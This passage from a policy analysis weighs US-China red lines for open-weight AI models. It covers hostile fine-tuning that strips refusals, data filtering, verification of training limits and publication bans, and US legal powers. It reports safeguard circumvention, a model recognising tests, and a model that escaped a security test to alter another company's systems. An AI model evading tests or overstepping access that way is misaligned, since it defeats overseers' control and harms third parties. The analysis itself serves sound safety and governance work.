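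The researchers also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" risk. A model is rated "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

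On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High", and OpenAI then published the weights.

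So a developer can estimate, before release, what an attacker could turn its model into. The result was reassuring because gpt-oss, even without its refusals, was not capable enough to be very dangerous.

### Can a model be made ignorant?

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, a developer could try to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by removing dangerous biology from the training data. They compiled a list of terms typical of such material and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strictest version dropped all the flagged documents, between 8 and 9 percent of the main training data. A looser version used a second program to identify and keep harmless documents among those flagged for the last stage of training. The filtering added less than 1 percent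 to the computation.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and tested them with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to weapons. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Earlier safeguards had mostly failed within a few hundred steps of training meant to undo them, often within a few dozen. The filtered models substantially resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text.

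This is the best result so far for a safeguard that survives release, but 300 million tokens is about one two-thousandth of the text on which the models were trained. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so the attack needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 chip can do in less than a day. OpenAI's imagined attacker could use thousands of times as much computation. The models were also tiny compared with Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights, and a larger model may be able to infer more of what its developer removed.

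Even on small models, filtering doesn't stop a model from using the missing information if someone supplies it, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a different safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, helped. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

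OpenAI's experience suggests that light filtering does little. It filtered harmful content out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. Perhaps a model learns a subject nearly as well from half the material, so a developer has to remove almost all of it. That would be a greater sacrifice for a company that wants to sell its model to biologists.

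Filtering also suits some red lines better than others. Knowledge about pathogens is found in a recognizable set of documents. Hacking, however, depends on general programming skill, which many customers want. Deleting the documents that teach a model to deceive or seek power would mean deleting much of human writing. Of the five Beijing lines, filtering could realistically enforce only part of the one about weapons.

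Other researchers are trying to make the weights themselves resist tampering, but the results from 2026 are mostly discouraging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks defeat existing defenses, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defenses weaken as an attacker continues training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes exposing models to more simulated attacks during their original training, which may well make attacks harder. But the developer can't strengthen a copy that someone has already downloaded, so an attacker can always keep working against the defenses it has.

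These limits matter for proposals that rely on safeguards instead of a ban on releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could respond to biological risks by requiring filtered training data and trained refusals while still allowing open releases. Judging by the evidence so far, the filtering would delay misuse for a while, and the refusals would stop only people who don't try hard. Hedlin wants American researchers to develop guardrails that attackers can't easily remove, and to share them with China as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The two governments could sensibly cooperate on this, but nobody has such guardrails yet, so they would be sharing a research program.

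### Does a behavioral rule need someone in control?

The case against behavioral red lines for open models is that a rule about behavior can bind only if someone who controls the behavior can be held to it. By this argument, nobody controls a model's behavior after its release, so the rule can't bind.

A model trained never to copy itself without permission will usually still refuse to do so on a stranger's computer, where its developer can't supervise it. This helps prevent accidental violations, because many users have no reason to remove the training. A hospital that downloads a model to summarize records, for example, doesn't want it to spread to other machines. Red lines against self-copying, power-seeking and deception might therefore hold in most copies, though fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its safeguards by mistake.

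The objection fails for deliberate misuse. People who want help with a weapon are the ones with a motive to remove the refusal, so it would remain in copies whose users weren't seeking that help.

Each operator controls their own copy of a released model, and often more than the weights, so the claim that nobody is in control after release is too strong. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the "harness", the software that lets a model run code and open files. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face likewise argued that safety depends increasingly on the whole system, including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A bank that runs Kimi K3 can limit its permissions and record what it does. A government can require the bank to do so, and can prosecute anyone who uses a model to break into a network.

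After a model's weights are released, no person or company controls every copy. Laws on operators could still prevent many harms that come from carelessness, but they would do much less to prevent a harm that needs only one copy and one person willing to break the law. People propose red lines mainly to prevent harms of this second kind. Washington and Beijing also could not enforce such laws on operators in other countries.

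### A duty on the developer before release

A supporter of red lines can reply that developers should have to show, before publishing the weights, that the model stays below the line even after hostile fine-tuning. The developer is an identifiable company under some government's law, and at that point it still has full control of the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a related proposal, that the openness of a release should depend on how much safety the developer has demonstrated.

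In this form the red line can bind, but it has become a rule about capability. The Beijing statement was already close to this, since three of its five lines concern what a system is "able to" do. For a closed model, "able to" can reasonably mean able with its safeguards on, but for an open-weight model it has to mean able with every removable safeguard gone.

On that reading, Kimi K3 may already have crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks. It completed an attack on the simulated network in only one of ten attempts, and the network had no active defenders, so it is debatable whether the model is "able to" cause serious losses on its own. But if the two governments adopted that line tomorrow, a model that neither could withdraw might already violate it.

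A test based on hostile fine-tuning can also miss things:

- Stronger attackers. OpenAI's imagined attacker had a budget of at least a million dollars. An intelligence service, or a rival AI developer, has far more.
- Later methods. The test uses the techniques of the release date, while the weights stay available. Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to the much better hacker GLM-5.3 by further training alone.
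- Other tools. A model that lacks some knowledge can get it from documents, a search engine or another model. OpenAI gave its model a web browser for this reason, but nobody can test every combination.
- The distance between a test and a weapon. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions as a stand-in. A good score doesn't prove that a novice could succeed in a laboratory, and a mediocre one doesn't prove the opposite.
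- Models that recognize tests. Anzen Research found that Kimi K3 nearly always did. Training a model hard to score well should reduce the risk that it hides an ability, but may not remove it.

An agreement would need a fixed capability ceiling, because a limit measured against existing open models can rise with each release. OpenAI gave extra weight to how much gpt-oss would add to what existing open models could already do, and judged the addition small. That is reasonable for one release, but if every developer may exceed the best open model by 4 points, five successive releases can raise the level of open models by 20 points without anyone breaking the rule. OpenAI also had a fixed ceiling, its "High" level, which prevents this.

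The OECD-hosted article concedes that developers of today's language models "probably" can't prove that their systems will never cross a red line, even with safeguards. It argues that they should bear the burden of proof anyway, as the operator of a nuclear plant does. Applied to open weights, that strict standard would block nearly every capable release, including models that defenders such as Hugging Face have found useful. A looser standard would allow most of these releases, but some tests would turn out to have been wrong.

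## Is a promise not to release weights easier to verify than a limit on training?

The United States and China could check a promise not to publish weights much more easily than a limit on training, because anyone with an internet connection can see a breach. But by then people have downloaded copies that nobody can recall. Checking a limit on training takes inspectors, sensors and informants, and some of the equipment doesn't exist yet, but it can reveal a violation while there is still time to stop it.

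### How good does verification have to be?

Woolf (2011) told the US Congress in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that no treaty is fully verifiable. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. The Reagan administration wanted to catch smaller violations too, and called its stricter standard "effective verification". Woolf found that the two standards were much alike in practice.

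Both standards depend on time, as does the "timely warning" standard in American nuclear law. Before the United States lets another country extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, officials have to consider how soon they would learn of any diversion. Under *42 USC 2160*, the warning should come "well in advance" of when the country could turn the material into a bomb. Officials have not always held to this standard. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes its systematic dismantling from 1978 to 1996.

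A warning is possible with plutonium because making a bomb takes time. For an AI agreement, the equivalent is the time between the first detectable sign of a breach and the moment it becomes irreversible. A large training run lasts weeks or months, but copying the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 over a one-gigabit office connection takes about three hours.

### Checking a limit on training

Each government would need to know where the other's AI chips are and what they are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of hunting for secret data centers, since very few companies can make advanced chips. That works for new chips but not for those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist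 worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government hides its chips, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. They concede that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

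A hidden site of 10,000 chips would be a serious gap in verifying a limit on training. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would complete 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. They could match the computation Epoch estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5 in under three weeks.

Open weights make a limit on training even harder to verify, because an evader can start from a published model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, 1 percent is 10²³, which 100 H100 chips could complete in about a month. Those chips would fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. One draft agreement in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey caps such further training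 at 10²³ operations, but to enforce the cap, inspectors would have to find sites as small as that container.

Inspectors could start work at a government's declared sites as soon as it let them in. They would count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records, and install cameras. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and allows inspections of any site at short notice, but no country has ever requested one.

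Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the men had allegedly already shipped the real servers, so they set out dummies with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines run. They also favor a remote check in which a chip responds to signals from trusted servers. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a fast enough response shows that the chip is nearby.

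Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing. One approach is to audit computing time. The operator logs what every chip has done, inspectors verify the log, and the site passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could test the log by repeating some of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. Software can also recognize training from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a system that did so with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only in data centers whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Meters built into chips could give firmer evidence, but chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and the new chips would take about four more years to become widespread.

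Scher and Thiergart favor the cruder method of restricting the data connections between small groups of chips. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions but could not be used efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up but would not have to see any code.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) surveys 28 ways to check a ban on certain research and rates whistleblowers and intelligence work the most effective against covert projects. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. But engineers seem less likely to inform on their own country to its main rival, and offering their families asylum, as Scher suggests, would only partly change that.

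| Method | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | High | Ansari; Avellar and Grunewald |
| Satellite images | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts | None on the ground | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Whistleblower programs | Usable now | Low | Scher |
| Location checks by signal delay | About a year | Low | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Recognizing training from power and network data | Usable now with cooperative operators, later with others | Operators hand over data | Ansari |
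| Meters built into chips | Six to eight years or more | High, with objections over sovereignty | Ansari |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most optimistic assessment in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a state that cheated would have to evade all six. But they expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes smaller ones, such as a project run from a shipping container.

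### Checking a promise not to release

A developer that publishes weights wants people to find them, so the other government can find them easily too. It can download the model, test it and compare the result with the agreed threshold. Someone could upload a powerful model under an obscure name, and the hosting site might not notice. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model, and that the site doesn't verify the parents listed for the rest. But the more people use a disguised model, the more likely someone is to recognize how capable it is.

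Private transfers are much harder to detect than publication. A company or ministry could give a drive containing the weights to an ally, a military contractor or an armed group, and nothing would appear online. The file's size may help a developer notice unauthorized copying on its own network, but it doesn't help a foreign government. To be confident that no copy had left, the other side would have to secure and watch the data centers where the weights are stored, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for monitoring how a model is used. A promise never to pass weights to anyone would therefore need monitoring about as intrusive as a training limit. A promise only not to publish them would need less intrusive monitoring, but it would allow the transfers that may worry governments most.

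When weights appear online, the government that promised not to release them can blame a hacker who stole them, an employee who leaked them, or a private company that acted on its own. Any of these explanations might be true. Scher doubts that corporate security can withstand a well-resourced state, so the accusing government could even have stolen the weights itself.

### How far can anyone trace a model's origin?

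Investigators can often show that one model descends from another. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) do this by comparing patterns in the models' weights. On GPT-2 and other small test models, their method perfectly separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from independently trained models. It also worked after Thakur and Khoury rewrote the weights to hide a model's ancestry without changing its behavior. Among ten public models of the Llama 2 type, it correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated.

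An investigator needs the weights of both models to use such a method. If a suspicious release seems to come from a closed American or Chinese model, only that model's developer can make the comparison, and its government may prefer not to know the result. An agreement could require developers to deposit a sample of their withheld weights in advance with someone both sides trust. The deposit could be small, because Bin Adil and Aamir can fingerprint a model from 100 to 300 megabytes of its weights, but it would cover only the models that a developer had declared.

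Distillation is a bigger loophole. A distilled copy of a withheld model would inherit its abilities but not its weights, so Thakur and Khoury's method would class it as unrelated. Other methods compare behavior instead. *Stemma* (2026) compares the choices that models make, without access to their weights, and *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that models favor when answering 250 factual questions. These methods can suggest that models are related, but *TokenPrint* warns that evidence from outputs can't reliably establish a model's exact origin. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most existing tests compare only two models at a time and use cutoffs found by experiment. It proposes a method with statistical guarantees, which a government would surely want before accusing another of breaking a treaty.

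Even proof that a released model was derived from a particular laboratory's model doesn't identify who uploaded the file, or on whose orders. The two governments could make that question irrelevant by agreeing that each is responsible for any release of a model trained on its territory, whatever the cause. This would give both a strong reason to improve security at their laboratories. But each would also be accepting a penalty if one of its models were stolen and released, even though the other government might be the thief.

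### Five points of comparison

| | Limit on training | Promise not to publish | Promise not to transfer privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | High at large declared sites, uncertain at hidden ones | Close to certain | Low without a spy or an informant |
| Time of detection | During the run, if monitoring is continuous | After the first downloads | Possibly never |
| Intrusiveness | High | Almost none | High |
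| Attribution | Fairly clear once inspectors find the site | Ancestry often traceable, responsibility deniable | The same, if a copy ever surfaces |
| Can anyone undo a breach? | Yes, until copies leave the site | No | Only if the recipient gives up every copy |

A training limit gives more timely warning than a promise not to release weights, but only if monitoring is continuous. Even then, breaches of the limit are less likely to be detected. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a regime which discovers a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A yearly inspection could easily miss a month-long run. A breach of a promise not to release weights is always discovered too late, however close the monitoring.

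Developers often give some notice before a release, as they did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If they keep doing so, a foreign government would have days or weeks to object to a release it considered dangerous. This would help if a developer had misjudged its own model, but a developer that meant to cheat would skip the announcement.

### Does late detection still deter?

A government might keep its promise because it expects to lose something after a breach, even if nobody can reverse the breach itself. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a way to think about this. In their model, state B promises state A not to arm. If B doesn't admit inspectors, the agreement can hold only when

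δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here S is the total benefit the agreement creates, which A can use to reward B for complying. In each period, λ is the chance that B's secret effort to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort while B is making it. The effort costs k. B can expect an outcome worth W once it is armed, and gets V if A catches and punishes it. δ reduces the value of later outcomes. The left side is the reward B risks losing, weighted by the chance that A finds out, and the right side is B's expected gain from cheating.

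A secret training run takes many periods, so λ is small and monitoring matters a lot. If λ is 0.1, increasing τ from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the term in square brackets from 0.28 to 0.91, which makes B more than three times as likely to lose its reward.

Publishing weights works at once, so λ is 1. Coe and Vaynman had slower kinds of arming in mind, but the formula still applies, and τ drops out of it:

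δS ≥ −k + δ(W − V)

Better monitoring would therefore not strengthen a promise not to publish. The promise holds if the agreement is worth more to B than publication is, and since publishing costs almost nothing, k hardly affects whether it holds. Negotiators who want such a promise to last should focus on what each side gains by keeping it and loses by breaking it. The calculation assumes that a government decides whether to publish, although in both countries a company usually does.

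### Why rivals prefer what they can watch from outside

Monitoring can reveal more than whether a side is complying, which the formula leaves out. An inspector who enters a military base to look for banned missiles also sees the rest of the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Inspections have to reveal enough to reassure the monitoring side, but not so much that it could exploit what it learns. No agreement is possible if one side needs more access for reassurance than the other can safely give.

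Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had little left to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside the other's territory. According to Woolf, the arms limits of the 1970s were verified mainly by satellite, and extensive inspections on American and Soviet soil began only with a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

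AI data centers look like a hard case for monitoring because the same chips may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Daley warns that a foreign monitor could learn how fast a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Better technology may not solve this problem. Encrypted reports could reveal less, but AI tools could infer more from whatever the monitor receives. A government also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored data years later.

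Daley cites the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. If the United States and China behave the same way, they will limit what each can already see, namely published weights and perhaps the very largest data centers. A promise not to publish weights is therefore more likely to be acceptable, even though it gives no warning.

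### Can anyone inspect an open model?

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open models are a promising place for the United States and China to start cooperating, because their weights are visible. They said researchers anywhere can check such a model against a standard without needing "blind trust or specialized infrastructure".

For a model that is already public, they are largely right. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it without needing permission from Z.ai or Beijing. Anyone who doubts the results can test an identical file. With a closed model, a foreign tester can't be sure that the developer has supplied the version it uses. Scher and Thiergart propose testing closed models in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

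Testers who have a model's weights can show that it is able to do something dangerous, but Scher notes that nobody can yet prove an upper limit on what a model can do. Testers also can't reliably tell from the weights whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, because methods for confirming what a model was trained on need further research. If an agreement required the kind of filtering that scientists recommended in London, inspectors would have to see the data or trust the developer.

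More seriously, testers can examine only the models they have. American testers could confirm that every model a Chinese company has published is below an agreed threshold. They could not learn from those models whether the company has a stronger one, whether it trained that model within an agreed limit, or whether it has secretly given someone else a copy. Loke and Casper point out that weights spread through decentralized channels that are often impossible to monitor. Open weights therefore make it easy to check whether published models meet a standard, but they don't help anyone verify that a developer is withholding a more dangerous model.

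The check also comes too late if testers have to wait for publication. A developer that planned to publish its weights could give them to both governments a few weeks early. It would lose little secrecy, so the trade-off that makes data center inspections difficult would be mild. But if the model failed the test, the rival government would already have a copy of a model too dangerous to release. A developer that expected to pass might accept that risk, but one with doubts would want the same sealed testing that a closed model needs.

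## Could Washington stop American developers from releasing weights?

A promise not to publish weights is easy to check, but companies publish most of them, so Washington can keep such a promise only if it can stop those companies. It could probably delay a particular release, but no current law clearly lets it ban releases in general, and the courts have never decided whether weights count as speech. The Trump administration also wants American companies to publish more open models.

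### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner inside the United States. It normally does this by writing a rule, but it can also impose the requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a letter.

On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter about two closed models, Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5, in response to a report that researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to steps against misuse (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). One was a new filter that blocks the reported workaround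 more than 99 percent of the time. The developer of an open-weight model could not have enforced such a filter.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm called the order unprecedented, partly because Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export. In three earlier opinions, Commerce had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once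 access returned. The suit therefore produced no ruling on Commerce's theory.

That weakness in the June order wouldn't matter for weights. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself.

The obstacle is that the export regulations exclude published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, they no longer cover unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. A developer may therefore need a license to send controlled weights to a foreign partner but not to post them publicly.

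Commerce could argue that weights remain covered until they are published, so a developer needs a license to upload them. The developer would reply that the exclusion exists so that people can publish without asking permission. It already covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that someone sends to reviewers or conference organizers intending to publish them. The developer's reading seems better, but a letter from Commerce could still delay a release while the two sides argued.

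Commerce could also rewrite the exclusion. Even after publication, the regulations still control some encryption software, as well as files that let a machine produce a gun or its frame. Commerce added the exception for gun files in 2020 and could try to add a third for weights above some level of capability. This is probably the most direct route to a general rule without a new statute, though it would invite a constitutional challenge.

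The Biden administration chose not to restrict the release of open weights. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, including some trained abroad on controlled American chips. But it left out weights that were freely available to the public (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*). It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model (ArentFox Schiff, *The Parting Blow*). The rule thus set a capability floor, measured in computation. If Meta or DeepSeek had published a model trained with more computation, some closed models could have become exempt.

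On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Commerce never completed the formal repeal. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. A later administration could in principle enforce it, but that would not stop anyone from publishing weights.

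### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block a wide range of transactions. *§ 1702. Presidential authorities* of the U.S. Code sets out the main powers and their limits. The broadest power applies to property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. It isn't obvious that an American company giving away its own model involves any such property, although the government might argue that foreign users acquire an interest when they download it.

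Even if they do, the president may not use these powers to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include publications, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. A file of numbers on a disk looks much like the items on that list. But people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, which isn't true of a photograph.

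One exception to the exemption for exports of informational materials covers exports that the government controls under two sections of an older export law, though under one of them only where the controls serve nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. Congress repealed both sections in 2018, which makes the exception hard to apply, even to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and might otherwise qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers emergency powers an even weaker basis for the June order than export controls, mainly because of this exemption.

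### Are weights speech?

Congress could narrow the exclusion for published technology and the exemption for informational materials, but it can't override the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which Washington once licensed as a weapon, and files for 3D-printed guns.

As a graduate student in mathematics, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, which required a government license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favor by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before speaking. The panel found it unconstitutional because officials had too much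 discretion and applicants had neither a firm deadline for a decision nor proper access to a court. The judges said they were not holding that all software is expressive. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the opinion, so the ruling is influential but not binding. The government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people can't. The court added that the government may regulate what code does under a less demanding test, which requires a rule to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict no more speech than necessary. It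 sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

The third dispute began in 2013, when the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for printing a pistol. The company sued and asked for permission to post its files while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016, again by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that files posted during the case would stay online essentially forever even if the company lost, whereas having to wait would harm the company only temporarily if it won. The government settled in 2018 before any final ruling on the First Amendment claim, and years of further litigation followed.

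The argument about permanence applies very well to weights. A government lawyer trying to stop the release of a dangerous model would surely cite it, and might persuade a judge to block the release until the lawsuit ended. But the argument supports only a temporary hold, because the court was weighing the harms of waiting.

None of these cases involved a file like model weights, which no human wrote. An article in Lawfare argues that weights fall outside the encryption rulings because people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work only as instructions to a machine. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, more cautiously advised the government that it might have to tailor any policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT 2024).

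The argument in Lawfare seems right about most users, who download a model to run it and would learn nothing from reading trillions of numbers. But some researchers examine weights to learn how a model works, and they could argue that weights are closer to Junger's musical score than to a machine part. Even if a court agreed, the government could still win under the less demanding test. It would have to show that the restriction targeted what a model can do, such as attack a power grid, and left developers free to publish papers, code and weaker models.

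A vague licensing system would be the hardest to defend in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI development and release, covers administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment as well as the First. It warns that requiring official approval may raise problems of due process, the right to fair procedure. A rule with a public threshold, a short deadline and a right of appeal would therefore have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than a letter like the one Anthropic received.

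### What the government does now

Administrations of both parties have been reluctant to restrict open weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, reviewed the question for the Biden administration and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and treated open models as an asset in the competition for global influence. It left each developer to decide whether to release weights and directed agencies to create a supportive environment for open models.

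On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The section that creates the framework explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

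That sentence limits only its own section. Another provision preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce used some of those against Anthropic ten days later. Still, the order gives the government no new power to stop a release. If a future administration made the framework mandatory, a developer could fairly object that the classified tests held it to a limit it wasn't allowed to see.

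Officials finished the framework in August and kept it secret. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that it covers only closed models. The article suggested that open models were left out because users can remove their safeguards, which makes a safety review less useful, and because the administration hopes for more American competitors to Chinese open models. The first reason is weak, since a developer can measure what its model does with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

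The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading developers signed on September 29, is also voluntary. The steps Reuters reported in December were internal safety teams and outside auditors. These might make a company more careful about what it publishes, but neither limits publication.

Two bills in Congress would change more, though neither has become law. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Because it targets remote access, it would not cover weights that are already public. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to a November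 account in the magazine Reason. This would affect release indirectly, since developers could not lawfully publish models they were not allowed to build.

### The case for restriction, and its opponents

On July 24, 2026, 32 companies and industry groups urged policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face among the signatories. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips for running models.

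MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the campaign went too far. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) opposes banning open models as a class. He wants the government to test them like closed models and ban those that fail. His best example is Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's plan to publish the weights is a poor reason to exempt the newer model from review.

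His answer to the problem of removable safeguards is less convincing. He says people can also strip safety features from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. They can, but the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and refuse to serve the people making them. He also compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, but guns are physical objects and can't be copied quickly in huge numbers, as model weights can. Copyright infringement, another of his examples, is a closer match, and decades of enforcement have reduced it but not come close to ending it.

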